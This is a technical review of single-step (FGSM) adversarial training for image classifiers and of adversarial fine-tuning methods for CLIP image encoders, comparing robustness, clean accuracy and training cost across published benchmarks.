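These calculations add only about 2% to the training time. On CIFAR-10, under the rules of Pan and Yao's benchmark, ℓp-FGSM reached 46.77% accuracy under AutoAttack, a large gain over plain FGSM's 37.28%. N-FGSM scored a point higher with about the same amount of computation.

Mehouachi and Jabari's best result, 49.62%, also used a noisy start and a consistency penalty, and training took 1.42 times as long as with plain FGSM. A control with the same additions but an ordinary FGSM step collapsed in one of three runs and averaged 49.34% in the other two. The new step therefore added little robustness to successful runs. Its main benefits were stability and about three points of clean accuracy.

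The stability may come partly from a shorter perturbation. On a CIFAR-10 image, p = 60 already limits the perturbation to at most seven eighths of FGSM's length, the same reduction as a plain step of 7/255 at a budget of 8/255. A plain step of the same length would be the natural control. On CIFAR-100, ℓp-FGSM without the additions still collapsed late in training with β = 0.04, and Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a larger β for that dataset.

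### Choosing the step size from the curvature

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, shortens the step when the loss becomes curved. Let s be the sign of the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives. A step of size a along s changes the loss by approximately

$$a\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}a^2\, s^\top H s$$

If the curvature term is negative, this rises to a peak and then falls. Calculating H would take too much computing, but the gradient after a trial step a₀ contains the necessary information. If that gradient is g′, the peak is at

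$$a^* = \frac{a_0}{1-v}, \qquad v = \frac{s^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

In the earlier one-pixel example, a change of δ altered the loss by δ − 2δ², so the slope was 1 at zero. After a trial step of 0.1, the slope is 0.6, so v = 0.6 and a* = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which is exactly where the loss is highest.

Like PertAlign, SORA gets g′ from the backward pass that updates the weights, which comes too late to set the step for the same batch. SORA therefore keeps a running average of v and uses it for the next batch, assuming that curvature is similar across images. It also replaces a₀ with a fixed 0.02, limits a* to 2ε, and draws each pixel value's step at random between 0 and a*. These changes make the rule practical, but a* is no longer an exact estimate of the peak.

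At a budget of 8/255, the step stays at its upper limit until v falls below about 0.68. On CIFAR-10, SORA kept the step at this limit for nearly all of training. On PathMNIST, it kept adjusting the step and reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. On ImageNet-100, it scored 18.56%, three points more than N-FGSM, and its clean accuracy was almost eight points higher. Teymourian and colleagues used the same settings for all their datasets.

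They also removed parts of SORA one at a time on PathMNIST. Without the curvature rule, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. Without the random choice of step for each pixel value, it fell only to 45.35%. These results support adapting the step to the curvature, but give little support to their argument that varied step sizes matter in themselves.

### Resetting the weights

Pan's remedy leaves the attack alone and repairs the model after it starts to fail, by resetting the weights, w, to their running average, w̄. After each epoch, training measures Rₜ, the accuracy under PGD-10 on images kept out of training, and applies the rule

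$$w \leftarrow \bar{w} \quad \text{if} \quad \max_{s \le t} R_s - R_t > 8 \text{ percentage points}$$

It allows at most five resets and waits at least three epochs between them. The reset threshold is based on earlier runs, in which accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best value during healthy training but dropped at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch of each collapse. The timing of a reset is critical. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%. With a threshold of 10, the reset came an epoch later, when the average had also deteriorated, and the model ended at 7.94%.

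The reset itself adds almost no computation if developers already check robustness every epoch. But it works only if the averaged model is still robust. With plain FGSM training, the averaged model gradually fails too, and resetting to it gave just 38.34%.

Pan therefore paired the reset with a stronger training method that combines a consistency penalty and a nuclear-norm penalty. Both penalties compare the attacked image with the unchanged one, which requires a third forward pass per batch. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about two hours for multi-step PGD.

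On CIFAR-10, this training method collapsed in two of four runs without the reset and in none of four with it, but the reset was triggered in only one of those last four. One of the two seeds that had collapsed now finished without collapsing or triggering a reset, so chance must explain that difference. Pan also calculates that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. Better evidence comes from a control that reset the weights at a fixed epoch in a run known to collapse. That run finished at 49.99%, which shows that resetting the weights to their average can rescue a run.

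### Comparison with multi-step training

The table gives percentage accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The three middle columns show results under AutoAttack. The CIFAR models are ResNet-18, and the Tiny-ImageNet models are PreActResNet-18, a variant of similar size. Most figures are averages over three runs from Pan and Yao's benchmark. Pan, Mehouachi and Jabari trained their own methods under the same rules.

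| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-10 training time (FGSM = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 82.36 | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 | 3.52 |
| Multi-step PGD | 85.35 | 44.33 | 21.44 | 17.04 | 3.48 |
| Pan's method with resets | 79.68 | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 | About 1.9 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 | 1.47 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 | 1.31 |
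| FGSM-PGI | 79.72 | 49.89 | 26.29 | 19.55 | 1.33 |
| ℓp-FGSM, noisy start and consistency | 78.23 | 49.62 | 26.40 | – | 1.42 |
| GradAlign | 79.39 | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 | 2.81 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 | 0.97 |
| ℓp-FGSM alone | 82.18 | 46.77 | 24.27 | – | 1.02 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66 | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 | 0.95 |
| Plain FGSM | 69.17 | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 | 1.00 |

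Plain FGSM scores well above zero because the benchmark tests the best model saved during training, not the last one. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM runs collapsed around epoch 20 of 100. The table therefore shows how robust a method can become if someone monitors training and keeps the best model, which can hide a collapse. High variation between runs is a useful warning. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 5.3 points for random-start FGSM, compared with 0.15 for LIET.

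How single-step methods compare with multi-step PGD depends on whether PGD uses weight averaging. Many of them beat PGD that doesn't use it, but the benchmark applies averaging to the single-step methods. Averaging also raises PGD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.33% to 50.49%, so PGD with averaging is the fair baseline.

The best single-step methods now produce models about as robust as those trained with PGD. Pan's method matches PGD on CIFAR-10 and beats it by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 points on Tiny-ImageNet, in about half the time. LIET comes within half a point of PGD on both CIFAR datasets and matches it on Tiny-ImageNet, where it takes 40% as long.

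These single-step fixes still have lower clean accuracy (the share of unchanged images classified correctly) than PGD training. On CIFAR-10, Pan's method is 2.7 points behind PGD with averaged weights, and LIET is 1.7 points behind. On CIFAR-100, LIET is about seven points behind, at 50.5% compared with 57.6% for PGD.

The comparison also favours the single-step methods. The best of them use extra loss terms, whose weights Pan adjusted for each dataset, while PGD uses an ordinary loss. Multi-step training can use such terms too. TRADES, for example, penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and attacked images. A single-step method that matches PGD may therefore still fall short of the best multi-step training.

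Results from different training set-ups are even harder to compare. Mehouachi and Jabari's method reached 42.43% under AutoAttack on WideResNet-28-10 and 46.77% on the smaller ResNet-18, but the larger network trained for 30 epochs instead of 100, with a different schedule. On the larger network, accuracy was almost nine points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, so PGD scores alone would have made the method look much more robust.

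The tests on full ImageNet use a ResNet-50 attacked by PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. After fine-tuning, ℓp-FGSM reached 28.35% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 19.79% at 6/255, compared with 26.28% and 17.12% for N-FGSM. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion had obtained 30.6% and 20.6% with plain FGSM and a different training schedule. Neither comparison includes a multi-step model, so these results don't show whether single-step training matches multi-step training at this scale.

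Single-step training has matched ordinary multi-step training on networks the size of ResNet-18, with images of at most 64 by 64 pixels and a perturbation budget of 8/255. CLIP usually takes 224 by 224 images, which have about 12 times as many pixel values as 64 by 64 images.

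## FGSM as a basis for training robust image-text models

Developers usually make an image-text model robust by fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder on adversarial images. Generating these images with FGSM, a single-step attack, would take less computation, but the main methods all use attacks with at least two steps. The case for training with FGSM therefore relies on indirect evidence from these methods and from single-step training of classifiers.

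### How current methods train CLIP

TeCoA, the starting point for most later methods, trains the encoder to match each attacked image with the prompt for its class. Schlarmann and colleagues see two weaknesses in this. The loss involves only the classes in the training set, so training can distort how CLIP handles other classes. The loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding, so training can arbitrarily change that length, which models such as LLaVA depend on.

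Their own method, FARE, uses no text or labels. If f₀ is the original image encoder and f is the one in training, FARE solves

$$\min_{f} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| f(x_i + \delta) - f_0(x_i) \right\|_2^2$$

If this loss were zero for an image, the new encoder would map every allowed perturbation of the image to the original CLIP's embedding of the unchanged image. A developer could then put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the language model.

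Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced PMG-AFT in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*. It keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two penalties. The first penalizes differences between the model's predictions on an attacked image and the original CLIP's predictions on the same image. Adding it raised average clean accuracy from 47.0% to 58.3% and robust accuracy from 27.0% to 28.4%. The second penalizes differences between the model's predictions on the attacked and unchanged images. With both penalties, clean accuracy was 55.7% and robust accuracy was 32.0%.

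The PMG-AFT paper is unclear about whether training used two attack steps or ten, but its timings suggest two. An epoch took 234 seconds with ordinary fine-tuning and 551 seconds with TeCoA, 2.4 times as long. Ten attack steps would have required 11 passes per batch instead of one, a much larger increase.

Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, put penalties of this sort into a common form. Let r be the difference between the new encoder's embedding of the attacked image and the original encoder's embedding of the unchanged image, with both scaled to length 1. The penalty is rᵀMr, where the matrix M sets how much a change in each direction counts. Comparing embeddings directly, much as FARE does, makes M the identity matrix, so all directions count equally. Comparing predictions over a list of class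 prompts gives, for small changes, a penalty of ½rᵀHr with

$$H = \frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j\, (t_i - t_j)(t_i - t_j)^\top$$

Here the t's are prompt embeddings of length 1 and the p's are the original CLIP's probabilities. This penalty applies only to movement along directions that separate the listed prompts, and mostly those between classes to which CLIP assigns high probability. The embedding can move in any other direction without penalty, even if that changes its similarity to texts outside the list.

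Their method, TRAG, uses the text encoder to choose M. It measures how the embedding of each ImageNet class name moves when the numbers representing its words change slightly, and it penalises image changes most in the directions where the text embeddings move most. TRAG averaged 59.6% clean and 35.1% robust accuracy, compared with 49.2% and 26.3% for TeCoA. But a version that penalised all directions equally reached 58.7% and 34.4%, so using the text encoder to choose M accounts for less than a tenth of TRAG's lead. The number of attack steps may account for some of the rest, since TRAG trains with five and TeCoA originally used two.

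The remaining methods change the training data or the texts. AdvFLYP, the method in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, fine-tunes CLIP on a million web images and their captions with CLIP's original contrastive loss. Its full version also penalises changes in embeddings and predictions. CAW, by Naghavian and Tavassolipour, gives more weight to attacked images on which the model is unsure of the correct class. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matches images with their own classes and with broader categories, such as "canine" and "mammal" for a wolf. ΔCLIP, by Wang and colleagues, is the model trained on attacked images from the start.

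| Method | Training goal | Attack steps | Training images | Training budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | Match attacked images with class prompts | 2, later 10 | ImageNet | 1/255 to 4/255 |
| PMG-AFT | TeCoA's goal, with predictions close to those of the original CLIP | Probably 2 | Tiny-ImageNet | Mainly 1/255 |
| CAW | Similar to PMG-AFT, with more weight on uncertain images | 2 | Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 |
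| AdvFLYP | Match attacked images with their captions | 2 | 1 million web images | 1/255 |
| Dong and colleagues | Match attacked images with classes and broader categories | 3 | ImageNet | Mainly 1/255 |
| TRAG | TeCoA's goal, with a weighted penalty on embedding changes | 5 | ImageNet | Mainly 2/255 |
| FARE | Keep the original embeddings under attack | 10 | ImageNet, without labels | 2/255 or 4/255 |
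| ΔCLIP | Match attacked images with captions from the start | 2, then 3, then 4 | DataComp-1B, over a billion web images | 4/255, then 8/255 |

### What these methods achieve

The next table gives average clean and robust accuracy in per cent from three sets of tests. Figures are comparable only within a column, because the datasets, encoders and attacks differ between columns. The first column comes from *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, which used AutoAttack on 14 datasets. The second comes from Cui and colleagues, who used 16 datasets, and the third from the ΔCLIP tests, which used 15. The tests in the second and third columns used only AutoAttack's two PGD-based attacks.

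| Method | 1/255 (clean / robust) | 2/255 (clean / robust) | 4/255 (clean / robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0 / 0.05 | 65.6 / 0.4 | 73.4 / 0 |
| TeCoA | 51.4 / 32.2 | 49.2 / 26.3 | 50.5 / 25.0 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3 / 33.9 | 54.1 / 32.0 | – |
| FARE | 59.5 / 21.0 | 57.1 / 29.3 | 56.4 / 23.8 |
| AdvFLYP, full version | 55.8 / 37.7 | – | – |
| TRAG | – | 59.6 / 35.1 | – |
| ΔCLIP | – | – | 71.2 / 54.6 |

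ΔCLIP is far ahead of the fine-tuned models at 4/255. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, it kept 88.0% accuracy under attack, while FARE kept 12.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on ImageNet alone makes CLIP overfit to that dataset. But ΔCLIP also has a larger encoder and was trained on far more images, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead comes from adversarial training at every stage. Its robustness is also uneven. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, its accuracy fell from 37.8% to 5.0% under attack, below FARE's 11.1%.

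Cui and colleagues also trained TRAG and AdvFLYP on image-caption pairs from another web dataset, using a somewhat finer-grained CLIP encoder. At 2/255, TRAG averaged 61.8% clean and 35.1% robust accuracy, compared with 57.0% and 29.0% for AdvFLYP.

The robust accuracy reported for the same model can vary greatly between papers. On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, for example, the original CLIP kept 42.2% accuracy under PGD-10 in the PMG-AFT tests and 0.8% in the AdvFLYP tests. Dong and colleagues got 10.6% with PGD-20. The higher figures probably reflect weaker versions of the attack, since the PMG-AFT paper reports only 9.0% under AutoAttack. PMG-AFT's own average in that paper fell from 32.0% under PGD-10 to 17.9% under AutoAttack. A future test of FGSM training would therefore need to compare it with a PGD-trained model evaluated with the same code.

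Results for classification don't necessarily carry over to chat models. Cui and colleagues put several fine-tuned encoders into LLaVA-1.5 without further training. Under their stronger attack at 2/255, captioning scores on COCO were 35.8 with PMG-AFT, 40.4 with TeCoA, 70.1 with FARE and 73.5 with TRAG. PMG-AFT and FARE had been within two points of each other in robust classification with the same type of encoder. FARE probably did better here because it preserves the embeddings LLaVA was trained on, while PMG-AFT only preserves predictions over a list of classes. An FGSM-trained encoder could also do well in classification but be a poor replacement for LLaVA's original encoder.

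### How close two steps come to one

Some of these methods are already close to FGSM. AdvFLYP takes two steps of 1/255 within a budget of 1/255. If such an attack starts from the unchanged image, the first step is exactly the FGSM step. The second step changes only the pixel values where the gradient has changed sign, and it returns them to their original values. For example, if the first step raises a pixel value from 120 to 121, the second leaves it at 121 if the gradient is still positive and returns it to 120 if the gradient is now negative.

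Even this limited correction could make training more stable. In the earlier one-pixel example with a loss change of δ − 2δ², FGSM overshoots to δ = 1 and produces an abnormal adversarial example. The slope there is −3, so a second full step returns to δ = 0. This still doesn't produce a harmful perturbation, but the model now trains on an ordinary image instead of an abnormal example. If abnormal examples help cause catastrophic overfitting, computing one extra gradient may remove much of that risk.

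In the AdvFLYP tests, most of the models trained this way show no sign of collapse. TeCoA kept 33.8% accuracy under PGD-10 and 32.2% under AutoAttack, and the full version of AdvFLYP kept 39.2% and 37.7%. The small gaps between the two attacks suggest that two steps are enough to avoid collapse at 1/255, at least for these losses, but they don't show that one step would be enough.

TGA-ZSR, a method that also compares the image regions the models attend to, is an exception. It kept 37.9% accuracy under PGD-10 but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. But Cui and colleagues report 37.7% for TGA-ZSR at the same budget under AutoAttack's two PGD-based attacks. One of AutoAttack's other attacks may have broken the model, which would point to gradient masking, or one of the evaluations may contain an error. The number of training steps can't fully explain the gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack, since two-step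 TeCoA doesn't show one. Still, testing TGA-ZSR only with PGD could have missed an almost complete lack of robustness.

FARE's results also differ widely between papers. At 1/255, its average robust accuracy was 21.0% in the AdvFLYP tests and 38.7% in those of Cui and colleagues, who kept each method's original training settings. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* describes training with a two-step attack. If its version of FARE was trained with the same attack, a weak attack could explain the low score. FARE's loss needs a random start early in fine-tuning, and two steps from there may not be enough to find a strong perturbation.

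### Do small budgets make FGSM safe?

The best argument for using FGSM is that CLIP training uses small budgets, usually between 1/255 and 4/255. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests on classifiers, plain FGSM training was stable up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 on ImageNet. CLIP fine-tuning can also be short (FARE needs only two epochs), which might leave little time for training to become unstable.

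However, the same ε allows a longer perturbation on a larger image. If FGSM changes all d pixel values by ε, the perturbation's overall length is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so at the same budget its perturbation can be seven times as long. Budgets of 1/255 and 4/255 for CLIP therefore correspond in length to 7/255 and 28/255 on CIFAR-10. If length determined when training collapses, the limit of 6/255 on CIFAR-10 would become about 0.86/255 for CLIP, and FGSM would fail at every budget in the table.

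The length of a perturbation can't be all that matters, though. Suppose someone enlarges a CIFAR-10 picture and its perturbation by turning each pixel into a 7 by 7 block. The picture looks the same and every value still changes by at most ε. The perturbation is seven times as long, but the extra length doesn't strengthen the attack. Larger images may still be harder to defend because an attacker can also use fine patterns that would not fit in the small picture, but they are not necessarily seven times harder. The ImageNet classifiers support this, since they remained stable at 4/255 on images much larger than those in CIFAR-10.

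FGSM overshoots when the loss peaks before the end of the step, and neither the budget nor the image size determines where that peak is. A developer could estimate the step size at which the loss peaks during CLIP training, as SORA does for classifiers. If that step size stayed well above ε throughout training, it would be much better evidence for FGSM than a comparison with CIFAR-10.

The ImageNet results leave little room to go above a budget of 4/255. At 6/255, training collapsed both with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's random-start version of FGSM and with plain FGSM in the comparison that Mehouachi and Jabari cite. The plain FGSM case is closer to CLIP fine-tuning because it also started from models with no adversarial training. A budget of 1/255 or 2/255 should be safer than 4/255, but how much safer is unknown.

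CLIP fine-tuning is short, but it still includes more than enough weight updates for a collapse. Two epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million images take about 20,000 updates with batches of 128, or 10,000 with batches of 256. In the CIFAR-10 run that Teymourian and colleagues tracked, accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD diverged after about 3,825 batches.

Counting updates is only a rough guide, because fine-tuning often uses small learning rates, so each update may change the model less. In the PMG-AFT tests, CLIP's weights moved further from their original values in adversarial fine-tuning than in ordinary fine-tuning, which fits the idea that a fragile model needs larger changes to become robust. But nobody knows how far the weights can move before single-step training becomes unstable.

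### The starting model and the likely savings

The starting weights could matter more than the number of updates. Classifiers trained from scratch often begin with a nearly linear loss, but the original CLIP has already learned complicated features and loses almost all its accuracy under a multi-step attack at 1/255. If its loss is strongly curved even within that small budget, FGSM could work poorly from the start and never produce useful training examples for the encoder.

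Wang and colleagues tried to train two versions of LLaVA on images perturbed to cause wrong answers. The version with the original CLIP encoder "completely crashed", while the version with ΔCLIP became more robust, which shows how much the starting model can matter. The attacks they describe for this stage take three or five steps, so the crash was probably not the catastrophic overfitting seen with FGSM. It suggests that training an ordinary image-text model on attacked images can fail even with a multi-step method.

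Zhao and Bagchi's experiment with Swin is closer to a direct test of FGSM, and their classifier did not collapse. But they started from robust weights and trained only the final layer, so training could do little to make the loss more curved. Fine-tuning all of CLIP's image encoder from ordinary weights is a much harder test.

Some of the CLIP losses might help to prevent a collapse. PMG-AFT penalises differences between the model's outputs for attacked and unchanged images, much like the consistency penalties that have stabilised single-step training of classifiers. Keeping the embeddings close to the original CLIP's could also limit how far the weights move. However, if FGSM stops finding harmful perturbations, these penalties will be small on its examples, even if other perturbations within the budget greatly change the model's behaviour.

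For small encoders, the time that single-step training could save hardly justifies the risk. Cui and colleagues timed the training of CLIP ViT-B/32 on two RTX 3090 cards. FARE took 3.0 hours, TeCoA and TRAG 4.1 each, and PMG-AFT 6.2. If FARE's time is proportional to its number of passes, switching from ten steps to one would save about two and a half hours. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that their ten-step fine-tuning takes only about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP.

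FGSM is more useful when the attack runs through a large language model or when training starts from scratch, as with ΔCLIP. A failed run also wastes the most computation in these cases. A developer could first compare FGSM with PGD-2 on a small encoder, using the same loss, budget and number of epochs and several random seeds. Testing both with AutoAttack would show whether the second step matters. Success on the small model wouldn't guarantee success on a large one, but if training collapsed, the developer would learn of the risk using little computation.

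### Limits that extra attack steps don't remove

Even a perfectly stable version of FGSM would share several weaknesses with PGD training, including lower accuracy on unchanged images. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, tested a TeCoA model fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255. It classified 64.6% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 85.1% for the original CLIP. Under PGD-10 at 4/255, its accuracy was 7.7%. Training at 4/255 instead raised that to only 11.8% and left accuracy on unchanged images almost the same, at 65.2%.

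The loss of clean accuracy usually grows with the training budget. Cui and colleagues attacked each model at the same budget used to train it, and measured average clean and robust accuracy. The original CLIP had a clean accuracy of 65.6%.

| Budget | TeCoA (clean / robust) | FARE (clean / robust) | TRAG (clean / robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 56.3 / 38.4 | 61.9 / 38.7 | 63.7 / 44.4 |
| 2/255 | 49.2 / 26.3 | 57.1 / 29.3 | 59.6 / 35.1 |
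| 3/255 | 42.9 / 18.9 | 52.5 / 22.8 | 56.4 / 28.1 |
| 4/255 | 37.5 / 14.0 | 47.7 / 17.9 | 54.6 / 22.2 |

Better loss functions reduce the drop in clean accuracy but don't eliminate it. At 4/255, clean accuracy falls by 11 points with TRAG and 28 with TeCoA. ΔCLIP's average clean accuracy was only about two points below that of an original CLIP model, so training on much more data may help. But that CLIP model has a smaller encoder. A fair comparison would use a model of the same size as ΔCLIP, trained on the same data without attacks.

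Robustness also falls when attacks use larger perturbations than training did. Dong and colleagues trained TeCoA at 1/255 and attacked it with PGD-20. Its average accuracy was 38.9% at 1/255, 25.4% at 2/255, 14.7% at 3/255 and 8.4% at 4/255. Training at 2/255 raised accuracy against attacks of that size only slightly, to 26.9%. Training at 4/255 raised accuracy against 4/255 attacks to 14.8%, but lowered clean accuracy from 52.6% to 37.7%. A developer who wants protection against larger perturbations has to accept lower clean accuracy, whichever attack the training uses.

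Chat models show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce six chosen messages, using ten images for each. Against a LLaVA model with a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, every attempt failed at that budget, but 65% succeeded at 16/255. A version with ΔCLIP and further adversarial training at 8/255 reduced the 16/255 success rate to 3.3%. With a TeCoA encoder the rate was 26.7%, lower than with FARE, but that version also described the attacked images less accurately at 4/255. Part of its apparent resistance may come from relying less on the image, which also makes it less useful.

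All these methods also train only on perturbations that limit the maximum change to each pixel value. On a 224 by 224 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, an FGSM perturbation at 4/255 has a Euclidean length of about 6.1. Changing 12 pixels from black to white has a length of 6, but it changes each of those values by 255/255. Max-norm training never includes such an image, however many steps the attack takes. Robustness to this kind of change therefore needs a separate test, as does robustness to stickers, rotations and other changes that a real attacker might prefer.

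The training texts also limit robustness. Dong and colleagues attacked TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE models using broader categories, such as "equine" instead of "horse". All three were less robust on these categories, and the perturbations also caused errors on the original classes. Using more attack steps in training would search more thoroughly for perturbations that raise the loss, but it wouldn't add the missing categories to the training texts.
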